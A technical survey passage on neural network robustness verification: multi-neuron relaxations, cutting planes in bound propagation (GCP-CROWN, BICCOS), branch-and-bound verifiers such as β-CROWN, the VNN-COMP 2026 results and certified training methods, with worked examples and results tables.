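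Together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the box itself, these inequalities describe the convex hull exactly. A neuron with 20 inputs can have up to about 1.8 million of them, but a verifier doesn't need to list them, because it can quickly find the tightest one at any given point. It sorts the inputs by their current values of tᵢ and adds them to I, smallest first, until the next input, h, would make ℓ(I) negative. A refinement avoids the sorting and runs in linear time.

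In the example, the triangle programme reaches its maximum at the input (1, 0) with a₁ = a₂ = 1.5. For the first neuron, t₁ = 1 and t₂ = ½, so I contains only x₂, h is x₁, and ℓ(I) = 0. The inequality is a₁ ≤ x₂ + 1, which the current solution violates because a₁ is 1.5 and the right-hand side is 1. The second neuron gives a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ in the same way.

The paper turns this into two verifiers. OptC2V solves the triangle programme, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and repeats this three times. FastC2V runs DeepPoly's back-substitution instead of solving a linear programme. It then follows the same linear bounds forwards to find neuron values that attain the bound, replaces the upper line of every neuron that violates one of the new inequalities, and substitutes back again.

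The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust. The last column counts the correctly classified images for which an attack found no adversarial example.

| Network and training | Triangle programme | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, ordinary | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200, ordinary | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
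| MNIST, convolutional, DiffAI | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 775 | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, PGD | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 446 | 482 |

On the smallest network, FastC2V took 8.7 seconds per image, compared with 50 for the triangle programme, and still verified more images. On the second network, FastC2V took 57 seconds and the triangle programme took 47 minutes.

The table somewhat overstates the value of joint constraints on the fully connected networks, because kPoly and PRIMA also use 0-1 variables to tighten the bounds on one layer. Even so, PRIMA left undecided about half of the images that the triangle programme could not decide on these networks. On the network trained with DiffAI, the triangle programme was already close to the limit, so little improvement was possible.

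OptC2V and kPoly verify similar numbers of images, but they use different information. OptC2V assumes that a neuron's inputs can vary independently within a box, which is true of pixels but not of hidden neurons. kPoly keeps some of the relations between hidden neurons but does not use the individual weights leading into each one. A verifier could add both kinds of inequality to the same programme.

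### Cutting planes inside bound propagation

kPoly, PRIMA and OptC2V all pass their inequalities to a linear programming solver, which is slow on large networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, showed how to use such inequalities in back-substitution instead. Their method is called GCP-CROWN.

It builds on an exact description of the ReLU with a variable p that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive:

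a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ up and a ≤ z − l(1 − p).

If p = 1, these force a = z, and if p = 0, they force a = 0. Letting p take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. A cutting plane, or cut, is an additional linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. It may involve the variables z, a and p of neurons in any layers. The joint inequality in the example is a cut.

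GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0. The cut in the example says that a₁ + a₂ − ½(z₁ + z₂) − 1 is never positive, so adding β times this expression to the margin can only lower it. A lower bound on

2.5 − a₁ − a₂ + β(a₁ + a₂ − ½(z₁ + z₂) − 1)

is therefore also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 0, back-substitution gives the old bound of −0.5. For β between 0 and 1, it gives β − 0.5. At β = 1, the terms in a₁ and a₂ cancel, no ReLU needs relaxing at all, and the bound is the true minimum of 0.5. Any non-negative β is sound, so gradient steps can tune the multipliers along with the slopes, as in α-CROWN.

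The cuts come from a commercial solver for mixed integer programmes, which are linear programmes where some variables must be whole numbers. These solvers have long been good at generating cuts. Zhang and colleagues turned off the solver's own case splitting and let it produce cuts on the CPU while their verifier ran on the GPU. The verifier starts without cuts and adds them as they arrive, so it never has to wait for the solver.

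The benefit was large on problems that also needed case splitting. On one CIFAR-10 network with 100 properties, the same verifier without cuts examined an average of 208,000 cases per property, took 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3% of the properties. With cuts it examined 2,600 cases, took 4 seconds and settled every property. On a harder set of 30 properties, GCP-CROWN proved 23 of the 27 that an attack had not refuted. The best verifiers in the 2021 competition had proved 11, and MN-BaB, which combines case splitting with joint constraints like PRIMA's, proved 10. The gains were smaller on larger, adversarially trained networks. For one CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.5%, while attacks showed that it could not exceed 65%.

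Cuts remain part of the strongest verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses GCP-CROWN and another cutting-plane method, BICCOS.

Other recent work tries to get the benefit of extra constraints with less computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses a heuristic to pick a small subset of neurons, computes joint bounds for those, and relaxes the rest one at a time. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses linear constraints to tighten the intervals of hidden neurons. With a single constraint on the inputs, the best bound over the part of the box that satisfies it is easy to compute exactly. When there are several, the method applies them one at a time, which gives looser bounds but is faster on large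 problems. *Fit-LRP* (2026) reports that *Clip-and-Verify* reduced the number of cases α,β-CROWN had to examine by up to 96%. *Fit-LRP* itself applies several constraints at once when it computes the final bound.

### The universal convex barrier

Larger groups and better cuts tighten the bounds, but they do not lead to a convex relaxation that is exact for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* for an idealised verifier with unlimited computation. The verifier uses the tightest convex relaxation possible when working one layer at a time, counting affine and ReLU layers separately. For each layer, it adds the convex hull of all the input-output combinations the layer allows, treating all neurons jointly.

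They prove that for every convex polytope X of inputs (with more than one point) and every number T, there is a ReLU network for which this verifier's lower bound is at least T below the true minimum on X. Because the network may depend on X and T, the theorem doesn't imply that the bounds are loose on any particular trained network.

With one hidden layer, the idealised verifier is exact. The margin is then a linear function of the hidden neurons, so taking their convex hull does not change its minimum. This is why a joint constraint could settle the running example completely. The trouble starts when another ReLU layer follows, as in a counterexample from Mao and colleagues. Take inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and let

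- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The reachable pairs (u₁, u₂) form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus the line segments from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. Its true minimum output is 1.

The convex hull of the reachable pairs is the larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains the point (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Constraints on later layers cannot rule this point out, because each one only relates a layer's inputs to its outputs, and (1, 1) is an allowed input. The verifier's lower bound is therefore at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

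Constraints that span several layers do not remove the problem if they span only a fixed fraction of the network. Suppose a relaxation can treat any consecutive 90% of the layers jointly. One can separate the two halves of the counterexample with layers that copy their inputs unchanged. With enough of these layers, no such stretch covers parts of both halves, and the same gap reappears. Treating all the layers jointly would give exact bounds, but computing their joint convex hull is as hard as the original problem. GCP-CROWN's cuts may span the whole network, so this theorem does not limit them directly, but finding enough cuts for an exact answer runs into the same difficulty.

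Mao and colleagues conclude that the name "single-neuron barrier" is misleading, because the barrier is one case of a universal convex barrier. They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks, and they have formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

### Two ways to recover exact bounds

Mao and colleagues also prove that the idealised verifier becomes exact if one changes either the network or the input region.

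For any network f and region X, there is another network g that computes the same outputs on X and for which the relaxation gives exact bounds. The construction adds a few layers to f that clip each output to its true range. Clipping doesn't change the outputs on X, but it removes the impossible values that the relaxation had allowed. This doesn't help with verification, because building g requires knowing the exact bounds. The construction also doesn't need a strong relaxation, since for one fixed region even a box analysis returns the exact range after clipping.

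The maximum of two numbers, computed as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is a more informative case because the answer isn't built into the network. For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output. kPoly gives the same bound because there is only one unstable neuron to group. But the ReLU's output is also at most 1 − x₂, which relates it to a second, stable neuron carrying x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides of this inequality gives the exact upper bound of 1. By nesting such networks, Mao and colleagues get exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs while relaxing only one ReLU per layer in this way.

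The alternative is to keep the network unchanged and divide the input region into convex pieces. If the image of a piece is still a convex polytope after every layer, taking convex hulls adds no points and the bounds on that piece are exact. If this holds for every piece, the smallest of their lower bounds is the true minimum. In the counterexample, three pieces are enough: the inputs for which u₁ = 0, those for which u₂ = 0, and the rest. Their images are two line segments and a triangle, all convex. The idealised verifier returns a lower bound of 1 on each piece.

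Fixing the sign of every ReLU would take six pieces here. Mao and colleagues prove that if a single-neuron verifier has to split until every neuron is stable, a joint relaxation never needs more pieces, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. In practice the advantage may be smaller, because a verifier can stop splitting as soon as a lower bound is positive, even if the bound is not exact, and a fast relaxation can process many pieces in the time a joint one takes to process one.

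## Complete verifiers: combining bounds with case splitting

A verifier that computes a single lower bound on the margin cannot reach a conclusion if the bound is negative. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again only those whose bounds are still negative. It can turn any of the relaxations described so far into a complete verifier, provided that the bounds become exact after enough splits.

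### Splitting ReLUs

For a ReLU network, the search works as follows:

1. Start a list of open cases with one entry, the whole ball with no ReLU fixed.
2. Take a case off the list and compute a lower bound on the margin within it. If the bound is positive, the case needs no more work.
3. If the bound is not positive, run an attack on the case. If the attack finds a counterexample, the network is not robust and the search ends.
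4. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU with input z and add two cases to the list, one with the extra constraint z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.
5. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, the network is robust.

The search is sound because the two new cases together contain every input of the old one. It is complete because each split makes one more ReLU linear, and when no unstable ReLU is left, a linear programme gives the exact smallest margin for that case.

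In the two-neuron example, linear bounds over the whole ball put a₁ + a₂ at 3 or less, which is too high because the sum must stay below 2.5. Splitting on z₁ gives two cases:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ = 0 and only a₂ needs its upper line. The sum is at most ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which never exceeds 2. This case is finished.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = x₁ + x₂. The sum is at most x₁ + x₂ + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). This case needs another split, on z₂.
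  - If z₂ ≥ 0, the sum is exactly 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If z₂ ≤ 0, the sum is exactly x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

Three final cases prove the property, one fewer than the hand calculation needed. The reduction is larger in bigger networks. If n ReLUs are unstable, a case resolved after k splits covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ activation patterns. The number of cases can still grow exponentially. To slow this growth, verifiers tighten their bounds again after splitting, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* points out.

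### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also split the ball by halving the range of one input coordinate and bounding the network on each of the two smaller boxes. Every neuron then has a narrower interval, so some ReLUs become stable and the relaxations of the others shrink.

In the example, halving the range of x₁ gives two boxes. The upper bound on a₁ + a₂ is 1.33 for x₁ in [−1, 0], which is low enough to prove the property there, and 2.67 for x₁ in [0, 1], which is too high. Halving the second box gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which are both low enough, so the verifier proves the property with three boxes. If it halves the range of x₂ instead, it needs four.

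Input splitting works for any activation function and suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. Halving every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split neurons instead. Input splitting is also not guaranteed to make the network affine on every box after finitely many splits, so if the smallest margin is exactly zero, the search may go on forever without finding a proof or a counterexample.

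### RefineZono and Charon

Two systems from 2019 combined abstract interpretation with optimisation in different ways.

RefineZono starts from DeepZ's zonotopes and uses a solver to tighten the intervals of individual neurons before analysing the next layer. In early layers it solves exact mixed integer programmes. In later layers, where these take too long, it solves linear programmes with triangle relaxations, and in the deepest layers it keeps the zonotope bounds.

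Suppose the example had another neuron with input z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 2.5. Zonotopes put z₃ in [−3.5, 0.5], so the neuron looks unstable. A linear programme leaves the upper bound at 0.5, but a mixed integer programme lowers it to −0.5, which proves that the neuron is always inactive. Solvers for mixed integer programmes use branch and bound internally, so RefineZono also splits cases, but it does so to bound single neurons rather than the final margin.

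*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) introduced Charon, which splits the input region. For each region, Charon first runs projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it attempts a proof with boxes or zonotopes, possibly keeping several of them separate as AI2 did. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two and repeats the procedure on both parts.

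The attack is useful even when it fails, because the lowest-margin input it found suggests where the proof will be difficult. Charon chooses the domain and the cut by applying a table of learned weights to four numbers: the distance of that input from the centre of the region, its margin, the size of the gradient there, and the average width of the region. It cuts either the widest coordinate or the most influential one, at a point between the centre and the attack's best input.

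Anderson and colleagues learned the weights using Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings one at a time and uses the results so far to choose the next. They needed only 12 training problems, all from a collision-avoidance network, and applied the learned policy to image classifiers.

Charon always terminates, because it treats any input with a margin of at most a small number δ as a counterexample. As the regions shrink, the sets that the abstract analysis returns shrink in proportion, until either the attack's best input has a margin of at most δ or the whole set has positive margins. Charon can therefore reject a network that is robust by a margin of δ or less, but it never accepts one that is not robust.

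Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 brightening properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time for each. Charon solved 60% more than their reimplementation of AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes. On the 585 properties of fully connected networks, it solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, which splits inputs by a fixed rule, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon found 123 counterexamples, Reluplex found one, and ReluVal found none.

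These results are good evidence that running an attack inside the verifier helps, but the evidence for the learned policy is weaker. Anderson and colleagues tested the policy by comparing Charon with ReluVal on properties that hold. ReluVal also uses a different abstract domain, so the learning may not explain the whole difference.

### β-CROWN: split constraints as multipliers

When a verifier splits a ReLU into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, the neuron becomes linear in each case, and the inequality constrains the network's input. Back-substitution can easily use the linearity, but its last step minimizes over the whole ball, including inputs that violate the constraint. Linear programming solvers handle such constraints easily, but they are slow and hard to run in parallel on a GPU.

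Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem by giving each split constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0, as GCP-CROWN later did for cutting planes. Suppose that the rival's score in the example were a₁ + a₂ + x₂, and consider the case z₁ ≤ 0. There a₁ = 0, and back-substitution gives

a₂ + x₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 + x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1.

Over the whole ball, the right-hand side reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1). But z₁ = 2 at that corner, so it doesn't belong to this case. Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂ is never positive in the case, subtracting βz₁ cannot lower the right-hand side, and

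(½ − β)(x₁ + x₂) + 1

is still an upper bound on the score. With β = 0, its maximum over the ball is 2. With β = ½, the inputs cancel and it equals 1, which is the true maximum in this case.

As in GCP-CROWN, gradient steps can tune the multipliers and slopes together. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron intervals, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the triangle programme with all the split constraints added.

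The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose another neuron has the input z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the search reaches the case z₁ ≤ 0 and z₃ ≥ 0. These constraints contradict each other because z₃ = z₁ − 0.5. Adding βz₁ − βz₃ to the margin can only lower it within the case, but this expression equals 0.5β, so the lower bound rises without limit as β grows and the verifier can close the case. Without multipliers, the search could fix every ReLU and still have a negative bound for an empty case. The verifier in Xu's earlier paper, *Fast and Complete*, had to call a linear programming solver to rule this out.

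A multiplier adds only one term to a neuron's coefficient during back-substitution, so a bound takes about as much computation as an ordinary CROWN bound. All cases use the same weights and differ only in their slopes, intervals and multipliers. A GPU can therefore process many of them in one batch.

The following results are averages over 100 properties of one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per property:

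| Verifier | How it bounds a case | Time | Cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Linear programming | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| *Fast and Complete* | Linear bounds without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's choice of splits | Linear bounds with multipliers | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB's choice of splits | Linear bounds with multipliers | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

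With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN examined about 5,000 times as many cases per second as the verifier based on linear programming. Hardware explains part of the difference, since the older verifier ran on CPUs and Wang and colleagues took its times from the original publication.

Stopping the search early still gives a sound result, because the lowest bound among the remaining cases holds for the whole ball. Used this way, β-CROWN proved more images robust than stronger relaxations without splitting. On the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons from the previous section, PRIMA proved 51.0% of images robust and β-CROWN 69.9%, in less time per image. For networks this small, β-CROWN used most of its allotted time to tighten intervals with mixed integer programmes. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, a semidefinite verifier proved 43.4% and needed more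 than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN proved 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. No verifier could exceed 76.5% on this network, because an attack succeeded on the remaining images.

### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of splits can greatly change the number of cases, but it does not affect soundness. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the aim as picking the neuron whose split most reduces the relaxation error of the whole network. Computing that reduction exactly would take two new bounds for each candidate neuron, which is too slow.

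The name BaBSR refers to both a verifier and its branching rule. The rule estimates, with little computation, how much each split would raise the bound, and splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the top few candidates from such a ranking, computes actual bounds for the cases they would create, and picks the best. In the table above, it reduced the number of cases by 59% and the time by almost half. On a deeper network in the same benchmark, it reduced the average number of cases from 205 to 41, but the time only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. Another approach trains a graph neural network to choose which neuron to split. Compared with BaBSR on the first network, it almost halved the number of cases but reduced the time by only a quarter.

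### MN-BaB and BICCOS: more constraints in each case

A tighter relaxation closes cases earlier but takes longer to compute, so adding one may or may not speed up the search.

MN-BaB, from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), adds joint constraints on several neurons to the bounds for each case. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, it was the fastest of three verifiers but proved the fewest images robust. It proved 71.0% in 21 seconds each, compared with 71.6% in 46 seconds for β-CROWN and 73.2% in 38 seconds for the older verifier ERAN. On a much larger MNIST network, where at most 37.3% of images could be proved robust, MN-BaB proved 19.2% and ERAN proved 0.5%. The comparison gives no β-CROWN result for that network, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the joint constraints.

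BICCOS, the method of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), gets its constraints from the search itself. Suppose that the verifier has closed the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are active and neuron 2 is inactive. With p = 1 for an active neuron and p = 0 for an inactive one, every remaining counterexample must satisfy

p₁ + (1 − p₂) + p₃ ≤ 2.

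The verifier can add this inequality to other branches, where it tightens the relaxation even if the search has not yet split those three neurons. Unlike an ordinary cutting plane, the inequality may exclude real runs of the network, but only runs in a case that the verifier has already proved safe. A cut that involves fewer neurons rules out more combinations of neuron states.

### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the cases

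Most branch-and-bound verifiers compute the hidden neurons' intervals once, before the search, and reuse them for each case. Recomputing them would tighten the relaxation, but it is slow because there are far more hidden neurons than outputs. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a full recomputation takes 10 seconds per case. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, takes 0.3 seconds in the same example. It cuts away parts of the input region using linear constraints that the verifier has already computed, then evaluates the stored linear bounds on what is left.

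When the verifier splits inputs, it takes the constraints from failed proofs. In the running example, back-substitution over the whole ball gives 0.5 − x₁ as a lower bound on the margin. The proof fails because this bound has a negative minimum, but the bound is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5. Only the strip where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 still needs checking, and new linear bounds on that strip show that a₁ + a₂ is at most 2.4, which finishes the proof. Clipping takes two rounds of bounds, compared with five for plain halving.

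When the verifier splits neurons, each split gives a linear constraint on the inputs. Relaxed clipping replaces the region with the smallest box around the inputs that satisfy a constraint. This takes very little computation but sometimes doesn't shrink the region. For instance, the half of the example's square where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 still touches all four sides, so the smallest box around it is the whole square. Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and uses it to tighten the interval of each selected neuron, which takes more computation.

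On the collision-avoidance benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On a benchmark of neural controllers, it reduced the number of cases by 96% but the time only from 115 to 84 seconds. On a third benchmark, with networks used in computer systems, it halved the number of cases but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks.

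The largest benefit was on drone controllers, whose properties must hold over a wide range of physical states. α,β-CROWN failed to prove two of these properties within three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it proved one in 22 hours and the other in 29, after examining more than a billion cases for each.

Zhou and colleagues also tested clipping with neuron splitting. The table shows the number of properties proved:

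| Verifier | Oval22 (30 properties) | CIFAR-100 (200) | TinyImageNet (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 25 | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 131 | 144 |
| Highest possible | 29 | 168 | 157 |

BICCOS's cuts helped most on Oval22, while clipping helped more on the two larger benchmarks. Even with both, 37 of the 168 CIFAR-100 properties that might hold remained unproved.

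The same approach extends to activation functions other than ReLU, where a split divides the cases into z ≤ s and z ≥ s at a chosen point s. The function is easier to enclose between two lines on each side of s, though it is still nonlinear there. On a small vision transformer with 76,000 parameters, clipping raised the share of properties proved from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

### The 2026 verification competition

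Developers of verifiers usually choose the networks, time limits and hardware for their own experiments, which makes published results hard to compare. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs all tools under common rules. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost, and the top four teams all picked the one with 32 virtual processors and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory. Each benchmark's proposer set its time limits.

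A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, earned nothing for an undecided problem, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Speed didn't matter as long as the tool finished in time. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The regular track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

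| Tool | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 998 | 1,639 |

All four combine bounds with case splitting:

- α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN's slopes, β-CROWN's multipliers and cutting planes. For smaller networks it can also call a mixed integer programming solver.
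- Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, mixed integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. It also uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow linear constraints on the error terms.
- PyRAT is an abstract interpreter that uses several kinds of zonotope. It splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.
- NeuralSAT adapts the search used by solvers for logical formulas. When it closes a case, it records a logical clause that rules out the responsible combination of active and inactive neurons, much like a BICCOS cut.

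Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new entry in 2026, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly with Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning the AI wrote the code from their instructions. Vibecheck finished less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN, which researchers had been developing for years, and had no recorded wrong answers. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh with 489.3 points, although it ran without a GPU. Most of Vibecheck's techniques were already in the literature, so its result mainly shows how quickly a small team can now turn published methods into a competitive verifier.

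SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of how much case splitting contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no case splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but only 27% as many proofs (544). It also ran without a GPU and took part in fewer benchmarks, so the lack of splitting does not explain the whole difference.

Participants influenced the benchmarks, which limits what we can conclude from the scores. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, which may favour problems that existing tools can handle. Several benchmarks came from competing teams, including those behind α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA, and teams could tune their tools for each benchmark. The competition results are good evidence about which tool to try first on similar problems, but they provide little evidence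 about how often verification would succeed on networks that nobody has prepared for verification.

The best tool on each benchmark always receives a score of 100, so a tool that scores near 2,400 in total was close to the best on every benchmark but did not necessarily solve nearly all the problems. Benchmarks also count equally, although one has 12 problems and another has 1,080. Those 1,080 problems all use networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons.

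The NeuralSAT and Relusplitter teams consider many existing benchmark problems too easy or too hard to distinguish modern verifiers. Relusplitter, one of the new benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove. Another new benchmark includes robustness problems chosen because α,β-CROWN had timed out on them.

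α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. NeuralSAT came second that year and PyRAT third. In 2026, PyRAT moved from a CPU machine to a GPU machine and overtook NeuralSAT, which lost points for wrong answers. The total scores are not comparable because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and a tool's score depends on its competitors. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed specifically to measure progress from year to year.

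## Training a network on its certified bounds

The same verifier can prove a great deal about one network and almost nothing about another of the same size. In experiments by Salman and colleagues, this difference came mostly from how each network was trained. Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the loss, so gradient descent adjusts the weights until a bound that takes little compute can prove robustness on many inputs.

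### An upper bound on the worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over the training examples small. Robust training replaces the loss at each example x⁰ with the highest loss in the ball around it:

minimise, over the weights, the average over all examples of max ℓ(x), where x ranges over the ball around x⁰.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training has to estimate it. Adversarial training runs PGD and uses the loss at the input where the attack ends, which may be below the true maximum. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that a small network still classified correctly after ten PGD runs of 200 steps each, although an exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network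 classify it as a two. Lowering an underestimate does not guarantee that the true maximum falls, so certified training minimises an upper bound on the maximum instead.

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The network computes each class's probability by raising e to the power of its score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. In terms of the margins, the cross-entropy is

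ℓ(x) = log(1 + the sum of e^(−mⱼ(x)) over all rivals j).

The loss therefore depends only on the margins, and it falls whenever a margin rises. Suppose that a verifier has proved mⱼ(x) ≥ Lⱼ for every rival j and every x in the ball. Then e^(−mⱼ(x)) is at most e^(−Lⱼ), and so

ℓ(x) ≤ log(1 + the sum of e^(−Lⱼ) over all rivals j).

The right-hand side, called the certified loss, is the same for every x in the ball, so it is also an upper bound on the maximum. If the certified loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the sum is below 1, so every Lⱼ is positive and the network is provably robust at that example.

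The certified loss can be too high even when every Lⱼ is exact, because two rival classes may reach their worst cases at different inputs, but the formula adds their effects as if both occurred at the same input.

Gradient descent can minimise the certified loss because fast verifiers compute Lⱼ from the weights with additions, multiplications, absolute values and maxima. These operations have gradients except at isolated kinks, so the software that differentiates an ordinary loss can also differentiate this one.

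### What a loose bound does to the weights

The two-neuron example, treated as a two-class problem, has a margin of 2.5 at the centre of the ball, which gives a loss of 0.08. At the true worst case, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The box lower bound on the margin is −1.5, which gives a certified loss of 1.70. Most of the certified loss therefore comes from the looseness of the box bound rather than from the network.

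Gradient descent lowers both parts, and it can do so in ways that do not make the network more robust. Suppose that training can change the weight s in

z₁ = x₁ + s·x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − s·x₂,

which is 1 at the start. The true maximum of a₁ + a₂ is 2 for every s between 0 and 1, so the worst-case loss does not depend on s. The box analysis bounds each neuron by 1 + s, which makes the lower bound on the margin 2.5 − 2(1 + s), or 0.5 − 2s. Lowering s raises this bound, and once s is below 0.25, boxes prove the network robust. At s = 0 the bound is exact, but the network now ignores x₂ completely. If other training examples can only be told apart by x₂, the network will get them wrong.

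Box radii grow with the absolute values of the weights, so minimising the certified loss pushes the weights towards zero, especially when the perturbation radius is large. Restraining weights in this way is called regularisation. A little often helps a network perform well on new data, but too much, known as over-regularisation, leaves it unable to fit even its training data.

### Wong and Kolter's dual loss

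Wong and Kolter were the first to train deep ReLU networks on such a bound. They compute each Lⱼ and the hidden neurons' intervals with the dual backward pass described earlier, so training can also adjust the weights to tighten those intervals. Their proof covers cross-entropy and any other monotonic loss that stays the same when all scores rise by the same amount.

Computing the intervals takes most of the time, because the method must pass one extra vector through the network for every input coordinate and another for every unstable neuron. On MNIST, a network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons took about five hours to train for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on one GPU, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

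Besides MNIST, Wong and Kolter used pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), smartphone sensor readings of human activities (HAR) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN):

| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, certified training | Accuracy under PGD, certified training | Certified accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
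| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 90.6% | 78.3% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| HAR, 0.05 | 95.1% | 92.2% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 84.0% | 79.6% | 66.3% | 59.3% |

On the three image datasets, the same bound certified nothing for networks with ordinary training. After certified training, the certified accuracy was within seven points of the accuracy under attack on those datasets, and within half a point on HAR. The only comparable guarantee at the time was 65% accuracy on MNIST, from a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer.

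### DiffAI: an abstract interpreter inside the loss

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, came to certified training from program analysis. Their system, DiffAI, runs an abstract interpreter on each training example and differentiates the result, which works because an abstract transformer is a function of the layer's weights. For boxes, the radius of output i is the sum over j of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, where rⱼ is the radius of input j. Its derivative with respect to Wᵢⱼ is rⱼ or −rⱼ, depending on the sign of the weight, so a step that reduces the output radius shrinks the weights on the inputs with the largest radii fastest.

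Zonotopes need far more memory than boxes because of their growing list of error terms. DiffAI's hybrid zonotopes are a compromise between the two domains. They describe neuron i as

cᵢ + (multiples of the shared error terms) + pᵢtᵢ,

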